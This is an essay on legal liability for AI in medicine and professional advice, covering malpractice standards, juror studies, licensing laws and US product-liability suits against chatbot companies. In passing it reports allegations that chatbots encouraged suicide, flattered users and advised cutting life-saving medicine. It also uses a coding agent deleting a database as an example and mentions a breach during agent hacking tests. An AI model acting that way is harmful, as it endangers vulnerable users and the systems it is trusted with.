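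The Bolam test reduces the extra liability that innovators face because it can protect two practices at once. When a responsible body of doctors uses AI triage, a hospital can triage with or without AI and not be liable for either method's mistakes, so it will probably choose the cheaper one. That is fine if the cheaper method is also safer, but the hospital would make the same choice if the assistant missed 8 emergencies instead of 4, as long as enough respectable hospitals used it.

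A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that the effect on innovation probably matters more than defensive medicine, because unnecessary tests mostly waste money, while a doctor who avoids a better treatment directly harms patients' health. This seems right for diagnostic AI that has done well in trials. But when hospitals buy AI tools before anybody has tested them properly, a rule that slows adoption also prevents harm.

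### After AI becomes customary

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once machine learning is shown to diagnose better than doctors, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use it. A doctor and a machine may do better together at first because they make different mistakes, but Froomkin and colleagues worry that as the machines improve, legal pressure will push hospitals to leave diagnosis to them. New medical data would then consist largely of the machines' own diagnoses, which human doctors could not easily check. The paper proposes changing the standard of care to require meaningful human participation.

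Their prediction is premature for courts that use the Bolam test, because showing that a tool is superior does not make it customary, and the Indian court expressly protected doctors who pass over a better alternative. A British patient would have to argue under *Bolitho* that refusing the tool was illogical. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose statements on new technology are influential but not binding, raised this possibility for a radiologist who does not use an effective AI system for finding tumours. In its commentary *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co still expects the Bolam test to remain central. The same question arises for other professions. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that the taskforce would compare a professional with a reasonable colleague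 of similar rank and specialism.

AI could also become legally required without anyone showing that it is better. Gibson (2008) identifies malpractice law's deference to custom as a source of feedback between legal doctrine and professional practice. Doctors who are unsure what the law requires do a little more than they think necessary. If enough of them do so, the extra precaution becomes the custom, and courts start to require it. A few large hospitals might buy a triage assistant partly to help them defend malpractice suits, and smaller hospitals would then have to follow.

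Using a customary tool does not protect a careless user. Clyde & Co reports that professionals risk a finding of negligence if they do not understand the tool, do not investigate it properly before using it or fail to oversee its output. The firm advises doctors who consult a chatbot to record the prompt, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. This record is easy to make and useful as evidence, but a doctor who accepted the answer with very little thought can still write a good explanation for doing so.

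If a doctor reasonably relies on a customary tool and the tool is wrong, the negligence claim against the doctor fails. Clyde & Co thinks the patient may then turn to the developer, but doubts that a standalone chatbot counts as a product under current British law. Once every hospital uses an AI assistant with moderate precautions, patients bear the remaining risk, and a hospital has no legal reason to pay more for an assistant that misses fewer emergencies than the ones other hospitals use. The developer has little reason to build a safer assistant unless patients can sue the developer too.

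The developer may also escape liability when the doctor was careless. Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, expect that clinicians in England and Wales would probably be held solely negligent when patients come to harm through AI. The Supreme Court of India warned in 2005 against blaming the last identifiable person in the chain, though it was writing about hospital accidents in general. A doctor can refuse to use a bad tool but can't retrain it. Hospitals are better placed to put pressure on developers. A trust in Britain's National Health Service has a duty to patients that it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming defective software. Clyde & Co urges hospitals to demand indemnities from their suppliers, which pass the cost of accidents back to the company that can improve the model.

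### Does malpractice law change what doctors do?

Economists have studied this mainly in the United States, where states changed their rules at different times. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes 2013) compared states that judged doctors by local custom with states that had switched to a national standard. After a switch, the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30 to 50 percent. Patients' health did not measurably change.

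This is good evidence that doctors respond to the content of a standard as well as to the general fear of lawsuits. It also suggests that the adoption of AI will depend on which clinics and hospitals courts use for comparison. If courts compare a rural clinic with the whole country, it will feel pressure to adopt what big city hospitals use, but if they compare it with its neighbours, the whole region can stay behind. Frakes's result on health is a reason not to assume that this pressure helps patients, though the study covered established treatments and AI tools may differ more in quality.

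Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied active-duty members of the American armed forces, who could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals. Their family members could sue over treatment there, and anybody could sue over treatment in a civilian hospital. When military hospitals closed, patients moved to civilian ones for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

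By contrast, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospital safety gradually got worse after five states limited damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. The study tracked adverse events that good care can often prevent, and compared these states with others that made no such change. A gradual decline is what one would expect if hospitals slowly spent less on prevention, but it also leaves more time for other differences between the states to affect the results.

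*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with liability risk and 5 found limited evidence of one. The review concludes that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Malpractice law clearly changes what doctors do, but there is only weak evidence that it makes patients safer.

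One likely reason is that insurers pay most of the damages, and doctors' premiums depend much more on their specialty than on their record. Another is that doctors already have strong reasons to avoid hurting people, including their training, their licences and having to face the patient afterwards. AI companies have weaker versions of most of these, so liability may affect them more than it affects doctors. The studies also compare more and less exposure to the same fault-based system, so they aren't evidence of what strict liability would achieve.

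If lawsuits do little for safety, their main remaining purpose is compensation, which other systems provide faster. James and colleagues describe schemes in the Nordic countries that pay injured patients outside the courts. Denmark's scheme usually resolves claims within nine months.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

A doctor deciding whether to follow an AI system has to guess how a court would judge the choice. In two experiments, American adults played the part of jurors.

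Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 people a short description of a doctor who received a treatment recommendation from an AI system. In the four versions, the AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants thought better of doctors who accepted it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not similarly improve participants' view of the doctor.

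These results suggest that following AI advice that departs from custom may be less legally risky than Parchomovsky and Stein's theory implies. If jurors give doctors little credit for sticking to custom when the AI disagrees, early adopters face little extra liability. In the worked case, the hospital's $4 penalty for switching to the assistant would shrink or disappear.

In a randomized experiment published in NEJM AI, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. Some participants learned that an AI system had also missed the problem, others learned that it had found it, and others read nothing about AI. In the brain-bleed version, about 56 percent sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed (a difference small enough to be chance),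 and 73 percent when the AI had found it. Participants were more forgiving of the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

An AI system therefore adds considerable risk for a radiologist when it disagrees with her, and gives her little protection when it agrees. Her obvious response is to follow up nearly everything it flags. A triage nurse would have the same reason to send in any patient whom the assistant calls urgent, even one who plainly has a cold. The hospital could reduce this pressure by recording how often the assistant raises false alarms and presenting those figures in court.

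The result might also lead a hospital to delay buying a helpful tool, or to set it to raise fewer warnings. Installing the assistant creates a record of every warning the nurses override, which a patient's lawyer can use as evidence. A hospital without the assistant has no such record.

Participants in both experiments read about a page of text, whereas real jurors hear rival experts, receive the judge's instructions about professional custom and argue with one another, which might bring their verdicts closer to the formal rule. The results matter less in England and India, where judges or consumer commissions decide these cases. But most American malpractice claims that end in payment are settled, and lawyers settle according to their guesses about juries. A doctor who believes that juries punish people for ignoring AI will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

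### Could AI engineers be professionals?

The professionals discussed so far use AI systems. Choi would focus negligence law on the engineers who design, test and maintain them. In Choi's view, rules that focus on the technology instead, including product liability and strict liability, let these engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause.

Choi considers four standards of care but doubts that two of them, a fiduciary's duty of loyalty and the "utmost care" that innkeepers owe their guests, would make clear what developers should do differently. Under the third, ordinary reasonable care, developers would be judged against what a reasonably prudent AI modeller would have done. Courts would expect familiarity with common techniques but not cutting-edge research. This standard works well when a community broadly agrees on what good work looks like, but software developers have never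 agreed on that. Choi therefore thinks the fourth, the customary standard that applies to doctors and lawyers, is arguably a better fit for AI, because practices are changing fast and courts would leave room for different approaches.

Choi sees two advantages in professional negligence over leaving the industry to regulate itself. Experts would have to describe the industry's customs in court, which would make those customs public. And a court could still punish obviously unacceptable practices, just as it can punish a surgeon who operates on the wrong leg without expert testimony. Choi wants someone to compile a list of the worst AI development practices, as organizations have started to do for cybersecurity.

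The proposal has a gap because AI safety may not have established practices for a court to defer to. The customary standard needs such practices, even though it exists because experts disagree. Choi notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges, in its risk management framework, a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks. Choi sees some reason for optimism because commercial AI systems rely on a fairly narrow set of methods and the community that builds them is small. But companies that train very similar networks can still disagree about how much testing is enough.

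A small professional community is also a problem for safety, because the "responsible body" of peers for a frontier developer would be the staff of a few rival companies, all under pressure to release models quickly. If OpenAI's competitors also tested their models' hacking abilities with few safeguards, that practice could help to excuse the Hugging Face breach under a Bolam-style rule, whereas under ordinary negligence a jury could decide that the whole industry was careless. *Bolitho* would allow a judge to reject the practice only if the industry's reasons for it were illogical, and "we needed to know what the model could do" is not. Medicine has less of this problem, because it has had decades of clinical trials to test its customs and most doctors do not work for a handful of competing firms.

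Customary care thus seems a poor standard for frontier developers until someone outside the companies helps set the custom. It may suit the smaller firms that adapt existing models for clinics or law offices, because many of them do similar work and a court could compare their independent practices.

*AI's Hippocratic Oath*, by the American law professor Chinmayi Sharma, proposes creating the profession that AI engineering lacks. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and the profession would develop technical standards for particular fields and discipline its members. Engineers would then have obligations that did not depend on their employer's wishes, and a say in design decisions that companies now control.

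The threat of losing a licence would probably affect engineers more than the threat of damages. No engineer could pay for a breach of thousands of companies' networks, but losing a licence could end a career. That risk would give engineers a reason to refuse to approve a dangerous release, and one they could respectably give their boss. Licensing would work best if a named person had to approve each release, as a licensed engineer signs off the plans for a bridge, because several hundred people who each worked on a small part of a model would not feel much responsibility for the whole.

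Choi does not think a profession necessarily needs licensing, but accepts that it could keep out people who casually build shoddy or malicious models. Restricting the workforce raises worries about international competition, and Choi suggests making licenses easier to get for people already in the field. Engineers would also need malpractice insurance, which nobody sells for this work, so insurers would have to guess at prices. If the law instead continued to treat engineers as ordinary employees, their employers would pay for their negligence. Companies might respond by giving more of the work, such as cleaning training data, to independent contractors.

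Professional status would also change which victims could recover. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, such as lost profits, in negligence cases, but Choi notes that this restriction does not apply to professional malpractice. If a coding agent deleted a start-up's database and the court treated the loss as purely financial, an ordinary negligence claim would probably fail, while a malpractice claim could succeed. Professional status would therefore increase developers' exposure to liability for some common accidents while giving them an easier standard to meet. American courts have generally declined to recognize a separate tort of "computer malpractice", so treating developers as professionals would require either new legislation or judges to change their position.

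### Chatbots without a licence

A chatbot that gives medical or legal advice has no licence, colleagues or professional body. The UK taskforce treats AI as having no legal personality, so responsibility always falls on a person or company. A company might still try to benefit from the professional standard by arguing that a responsible body of doctors would have given the same answer as its chatbot.

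The Supreme Court of India has held that professionals can be negligent either by lacking the skill they professed to have or by failing to use their skill with reasonable competence. A company whose chatbot introduces itself as a cardiologist has professed a cardiologist's skill. If the chatbot lacks that skill, the patient would not need to identify a specific careless step to show negligence. A company that says plainly that its chatbot is a general-purpose program has professed much less.

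American authorities have acted against false claims of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service matched the work of a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 under an order finalized in early 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI systems and their advertising from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the advice.

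These rules are easy to comply with. A developer can train its chatbot never to claim a medical licence without improving its advice. The rules still help, because people who know they are talking to a program can adjust how much they trust it. In the earlier model, this moves patients closer to perceiving the real risk, which reduces excessive use. But the rules don't give the developer a direct reason to lower the risk.

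Private lawsuits have tried to use licensing laws more aggressively. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman attack a settlement she had already reached with the insurer. Nippon Life complained about the cost of answering legal filings that it said should never have existed. A malpractice claim would not have suited it, because clients bring those claims over bad advice they received, and Nippon Life was not ChatGPT's user.

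Licensing laws have a serious weakness as a safety rule because they restrict who may give advice, regardless of its quality. A chatbot that practises law without a licence breaks them whether its answer is excellent or disastrous. If courts applied these laws strictly, a developer could comply only by making its chatbot refuse legal questions, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most.

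A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and stops therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. The law directly controls the activity level by cutting one use of AI close to zero whatever its quality, which makes sense only if AI therapy does more harm than good for nearly everyone who would use it. It is also hard to enforce against general chatbots, because people who can't find a therapist can still describe their depression to a chatbot that has never claimed to treat it.

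## Product liability in the United States: defect, and the line between product and service

Malpractice law offers little to Americans harmed by a chatbot, because no doctor or lawyer gave the advice. Families suing chatbot companies have therefore turned to product liability, usually alongside ordinary negligence. For the product claim, they have to show that the chatbot is a product and that a defect in it caused the harm. American courts have spent decades working out what a defect is, but few have decided whether a chatbot is a product.

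### Three kinds of defect

A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. These are the usual categories, and they come from the volume on products in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which many courts follow.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. The *Restatement*, as reprinted by Open Casebook, makes the seller liable "even though all possible care was exercised". This is plainly strict liability. The victim can show the defect by comparing the bottle with others from the same factory, without knowing how the factory checks for cracks.

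The manufacturing defect category rarely helps someone harmed by AI, because every copy of a model is the same. A faulty server can corrupt a model's answers, but most bad answers come from the model that the developer meant to release. A victim could argue that the intended design is whatever the developer's published rules for the model require, so that a chatbot that encourages suicide against those rules has a manufacturing defect. If courts accepted this, developers would pay for every breach of their own rules, however hard they had tried to prevent it, and would have a reason to publish vaguer rules.

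A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Courts usually apply a risk-utility test, which weighs the alternative's extra safety against its cost and any loss of usefulness. Suppose a company sells the triage assistant from the worked case directly to patients. If the company takes no precautions, a patient can propose moderate ones as a reasonable alternative, and the company pays damages. If it already takes moderate precautions, the patient has to propose heavy ones, and the claim fails because those would cost more than the extra harm they prevent.

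This is the Hand formula applied to a design. As under negligence, the company pays nothing for the $4 of residual risk, so it provides five million consultations instead of three million. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a textbook chapter, notes that the *Restatement* has been controversial partly because it seems to require the victim to prove an alternative design, instead of just allowing the victim to offer one as evidence.

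The risk-utility test still differs usefully from negligence because it evaluates the product rather than the company's conduct. In the earlier example, superficial testing satisfied the court because its paperwork looked the same as that of thorough testing. A patient bringing a design-defect claim does not need to challenge that paperwork. If a rival's assistant costs $1 more per consultation and misses half as many emergencies, that is strong evidence that a safer design was available. This comparison only helps if someone has built the better product and the two assistants serve similar patients.

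A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Ramakrishnan considers warning claims, like risk-utility claims, quite close to negligence in substance. Warnings are cheap, so a victim can easily argue that the company should have added one, and the company can easily comply. But under the *Restatement*, a warning does not substitute for a reasonably safe design. Otherwise a company could skip $3 of precautions and instead tell patients in small print that the assistant makes mistakes.

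### Stricter tests

An older test for design defects asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted this test in favour of risk-utility. The older test can be stricter because a product may fall short of people's expectations even if nobody could have made it safer at a reasonable cost. If juries decided that ordinary patients expect a triage assistant to recognize every heart attack, the company would pay for the ones the assistant missed and would stop at three million consultations.

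Consumer expectations can also fall. People who have learned that chatbots invent facts will not expect accuracy, so a company could benefit from its industry's bad reputation. A similar problem arises when courts judge negligence by custom.

California, where families have filed many of the chatbot suits, uses both tests. Under its Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if its design caused the injury and the company cannot prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Making the company prove this helps people injured by AI, because the company has the test results and knows what the alternatives would cost.

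In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. The test probably covers a chatbot that helps a teenager plan a suicide, but probably not an assistant that misses an unusual heart attack. In the second case, a jury would have to weigh the risks and benefits of the assistant's design with the help of experts.

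Courts can also infer a defect from the accident itself. Under the malfunction doctrine, the victim need not identify a specific flaw if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes don't fully explain it. A typical case is a new car whose brakes fail on a dry road. A coding agent that deletes a database when asked to fix a typo would also be a good candidate. The triage assistant is a harder case, since competent nurses also miss emergencies.

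| Claim | What the victim has to show | Does a company that took due care still pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its intended design | Yes |
| Design defect, risk-utility test | A reasonable alternative design would have been safer | Usually not |
| Design defect, consumer-expectations test | The product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect | Often |
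| Malfunction | The accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause | Often |
| Warning defect | A reasonable warning would have reduced the risk | Usually not |

### Why services fall outside

On 16 November 1963 a Mrs Newmark went to a New Jersey beauty parlour for a permanent wave. The operator told her the wave on special offer was wrong for her fine hair, and she accepted the one he suggested. The solution burned her scalp, her forehead blistered and much of her hair fell out. A jury found that the parlour had not been negligent. The trial judge had not let the jury consider a stricter form of liability, because the parlour had provided a service rather than sold her a product.

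The Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial in *Newmark v. Gimbel's* (1969). Justice Francis called the permanent wave Newmark received at a beauty parlour a hybrid of a sale and a service. If the parlour had sold her the lotion to use at home, it would have been responsible for a defect, and Francis saw no reason why applying it for her should reduce that responsibility. The price of the wave took the lotion into account, and she relied on the parlour to choose it. Francis also thought that strictly liable dealers might press manufacturers to make safer products and could recover their losses from those manufacturers. New Jersey Courts groups the decision with others that extended strict liability to houses and leased vehicles.

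The parlour objected that a dentist would not have been strictly liable. In *Magrine v. Spector*, a hypodermic needle broke while a dentist was injecting a patient's gum, apparently because of a flaw in the needle, and the courts held that the dentist could be liable only for negligence. Francis defended that rule on the ground that a beauty parlour advertises a luxury, while patients go to a doctor because they need one. He added that a doctor has to study each patient individually, and that nobody guarantees a cure because medicine is not an exact science. He also thought the importance of doctors' and dentists' services outweighed any need for strict liability.

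On this reasoning, a hospital that uses an AI triage assistant would probably be liable only for negligence, although several of the reasons apply poorly to it, since American hospitals now advertise and the assistant runs the same software for every patient. A company that sells medical chatbot subscriptions to the public is more like the beauty parlour than the dentist. But a chatbot supplies words rather than a physical product like the lotion, and Francis treated a doctor's opinions as a service.

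The exemption for professionals removes the pressure that Francis wanted dealers to put on manufacturers. As under malpractice law, a hospital whose AI assistant already meets the standard of care has no legal reason to pay more for a safer one. The patient may still be able to sue the developer, but only for a defect in a product.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Ramakrishnan finds the law unsettled. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that the ride-hailing app Lyft is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed product claims over particular features of social media platforms. That same year, a California state judge held that the platforms are not products but let negligence claims proceed.

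Courts have treated information more consistently. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The same reasoning could apply to bad medical advice from a chatbot.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of how product liability applies to chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after long conversations with fictional characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included giving characters human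 mannerisms, failing to check users' ages, and giving users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective.

The company also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, reads this as a warning to any company that supplies a language model for other people's apps. However, Garcia had alleged that Google did much more than supply a model, including giving Character.AI specialized computing power and helping to build its technology into the app.

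The distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to a language model, because the same training shapes both how it responds and what it says. A patient could bring a claim because the triage assistant had no button for reaching a nurse, but a claim about its wrong answer might fail because the answer counts as ideas. If so, developers would have a stronger incentive to add safeguards around a model than to make the model more accurate. Safeguards are valuable, but they do little for a patient whom the assistant confidently and wrongly reassures.

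*Garcia* never reached a jury because Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle it along with other such suits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed *Garcia* and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Other judges may find the court's earlier ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

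### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025, and the case could produce a more authoritative answer. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI replied that it had taken reasonable steps, including thorough safety testing before and after each release. Taking reasonable steps is a defence to negligence, but not to a pure consumer-expectations claim. OpenAI also alleged that Adam already had a mental illness, which is an argument about what caused his death.

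In February 2026 a judge combined *Raine* with eleven other suits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). The order paused disputes over whether the claims were legally sound until a new judge took charge. No ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product appears to have followed. The families who asked for the order blame ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability. These are features of the software, so the claims would have a good chance under the Florida judge's distinction.

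Other suits depend more on what ChatGPT told people. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medicine keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Their claim is much closer to the mushroom encyclopedia case. A woman suing over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI wants a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

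In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The eight state attorneys general who sued that month mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. California's attorney general sued in November, calling OpenAI a public nuisance (KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). Deception claims don't require ChatGPT to be a product, but a company can avoid them by promising less, without making its system any safer.

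### What negligence covers and product liability doesn't

Plaintiffs can win a case about design even if the court does not treat the design as a product. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young woman, K.G.M. The jury awarded $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70% and Google for 30%. The California state judge in this group of cases had rejected the product liability claims but allowed the negligence claims. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should treat platform features as products.

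Meta's share of the award, $4.2 million, is about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. One such award gives Meta almost no financial reason to change anything. But thousands of similar suits are pending in California, and a thousand similar awards would cost the companies $6 billion.

Negligence also covers situations that product liability leaves out, because product liability applies only when a company commercially sells or distributes a product. Ramakrishnan gives examples in which an AI company has done neither. A thief steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill people. A developer lends a model to an outside tester without noticing that the tester employs a criminal. A developer uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent, and the model encourages someone's violent delusions.

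The Hugging Face breach falls into this gap too, since OpenAI was testing its agents and had not sold them. The gap could be large for frontier developers, because some of the most dangerous models are unreleased. A developer that faced strict liability only for released products would have a reason to keep a risky model for internal use, which protects customers but not necessarily third parties. Negligence would still apply, and the rule for abnormally dangerous activities might too.

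Despite these doubts, Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict product liability for especially alarming behaviour, such as a chatbot actively endorsing a user's clearly psychotic delusions. This strongly suggests that the developer was careless, and making the developer pay for it would discourage few useful answers.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

A company that makes a prescription drug can generally satisfy its duty to warn by warning doctors, who weigh the risks for each patient. American courts call the doctor a "learned intermediary". The rule applies to warnings and doesn't excuse a defective design.

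The learned intermediary doctrine would suit an AI tool that marks possible tumours for a radiologist. The developer would tell the radiologist how often the tool is wrong and for which patients, and the radiologist could look at the scan and disagree. The doctrine is a poor fit for a triage assistant whose advice goes straight to patients, without a doctor's review. Courts have made an exception for mass vaccinations on similar grounds. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey also held that a company that advertised a contraceptive directly to women could not rely solely on its warnings to their doctors.

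Like the similar defence in Indian law, the rule makes sense when the intermediary can act on the warning, for example by having a nurse check the patients whose emergencies the model tends to miss. But a general warning that the model sometimes makes mistakes is nearly useless to a doctor who can't tell which answers are wrong. If a court accepted such a warning, the developer could escape a claim by adding one sentence to a manual.

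### Two bills and federal pre-emption

Two bills in the US Senate would settle parts of this in opposite ways. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. Developers would also be liable for distributing a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, however careful they had been. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as its developer. States could still pass stronger laws.

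Under the bill, victims would find it much easier to get past the question of whether an AI system is a product than to win their cases. Those claiming a design defect would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, so that part of the bill would work much like negligence.

Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the model's specifications and a model card describing its training, performance and limits, give professionals clear documentation of known failures, and update all of these promptly. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

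The RISE Act would extend the idea behind the learned-intermediary rule from warnings to nearly every claim. If a radiologist reasonably relied on a tool that missed a tumour, the patient could recover from neither the radiologist nor the developer. The developer would have a strong legal reason to document the tool's flaws but little legal reason to fix them. Pressure to fix them would have to come from radiologists choosing better tools, and the Act's disclosure condition would help them choose.

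The bills conflict mainly over professional tools, since the RISE Act would not protect a company whose chatbot advises the public directly. Neither has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *Law Proofing the Future* opposes technology-specific laws in general, because large companies tend to shape them and they quickly become outdated. It would leave the courts to adapt general rules. That would preserve flexibility, but a family suing today could wait years to find out whether ChatGPT is a product.

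Congress can also override, or pre-empt, state liability law without creating a new right to sue, as it has for some medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has been through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. Most AI devices instead reach the market by showing that they are similar to an existing device, an easier route that usually leaves lawsuits available. A developer could therefore gain legal protection by choosing the more demanding review. This is better for patients than the RISE Act's approach, because a regulator checks the evidence of safety before the developer is protected.

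Attempts at broader pre-emption have made less progress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law overriding them. An executive order cannot abolish state product liability, and Congress does not appear to have done so for AI.

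### Does product liability make products safer?

Small aircraft provide some of the best evidence. American production fell from about 18,000 a year in the late 1970s to under 1,000 in the early 1990s, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used this age limit to compare aircraft whose manufacturers were no longer liable with aircraft whose manufacturers still were.

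The probability of an accident fell by about 14% when manufacturers' liability ended. Owners retired some older aircraft, flew less at night and took more precautions, such as filing flight plans and wearing seat belts. Accidents that did not involve mechanical failure, which pilots could do most to prevent, fell notably. These are two-sided accidents in the care model, where victims who expect compensation are less careful.

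The finding applies best to AI customers who resemble pilots, such as businesses that decide whether to back up a database before giving a coding agent access to it. It applies much less to distressed teenagers. It also does not show that liability fails to improve design, because the aircraft were already 18 years old and their manufacturers had made the important design choices long before.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines medical implants. Around 1990, after the small company that made faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. Patenting of implants fell by about 36% relative to other medical devices, but the suppliers' patenting of such materials did not measurably change.

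The suppliers earned very little from each implant and risked a large lawsuit over it. A model developer that charges a hospital five cents for the computing behind a triage consultation could be in the same position, because it will not want to bear $4 of expected harm. In theory it could raise its price to $4.05, and the hospital would pay because the consultations are worth more than that. In practice it might forbid medical use, as DuPont and the others did with implants. Galasso and Luo's result shows that liability can remove products from the market. But because patents measure innovation and not safety, the result doesn't show how many of the lost implants would have helped patients and how many would have hurt them.

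Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied American manufacturers in the early 1980s. Higher expected liability costs went with more research and more new products when those costs were low or moderate, and with less of both when they were very high. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on production processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid design claims.

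This suggests that moderate liability encourages companies to redesign products instead of abandoning them. But companies that face more lawsuits differ in other ways, and the study doesn't show that the new products were safer or where an AI developer would fall on the curve. A $6 million award is trivial for the largest developers but could ruin a start-up that adapts their models for clinics.

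### What chatbot companies changed after families sued

Chatbot companies have changed their products soon after lawsuits. Some changes made each conversation safer (more care), and others reduced the number of conversations (less activity).

| Date | Company | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, as Garcia sued | Character.AI | Pointed users who mention self-harm to a suicide helpline, and reminded them of the time after an hour | Care |
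| December 2024, days after two more families sued | Character.AI | Introduced a more restricted model for teenagers | Care |
| September 2025, a month after the Raines sued | OpenAI | Introduced parental controls, with alerts about signs of acute distress and hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT | Mostly care |
| November 2025, while the suits continued | Character.AI | Barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters | Activity |

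Character.AI first tried to make teenagers' conversations safer and a year later ended most of them, as the theory predicts for a company that finds its safeguards inadequate. A ban removes the remaining risk of those conversations along with any benefit, so it is worthwhile only if the company can't make them safe enough. Its effect also depends on the company identifying minors correctly, and some minors will move to another chatbot with fewer safeguards.

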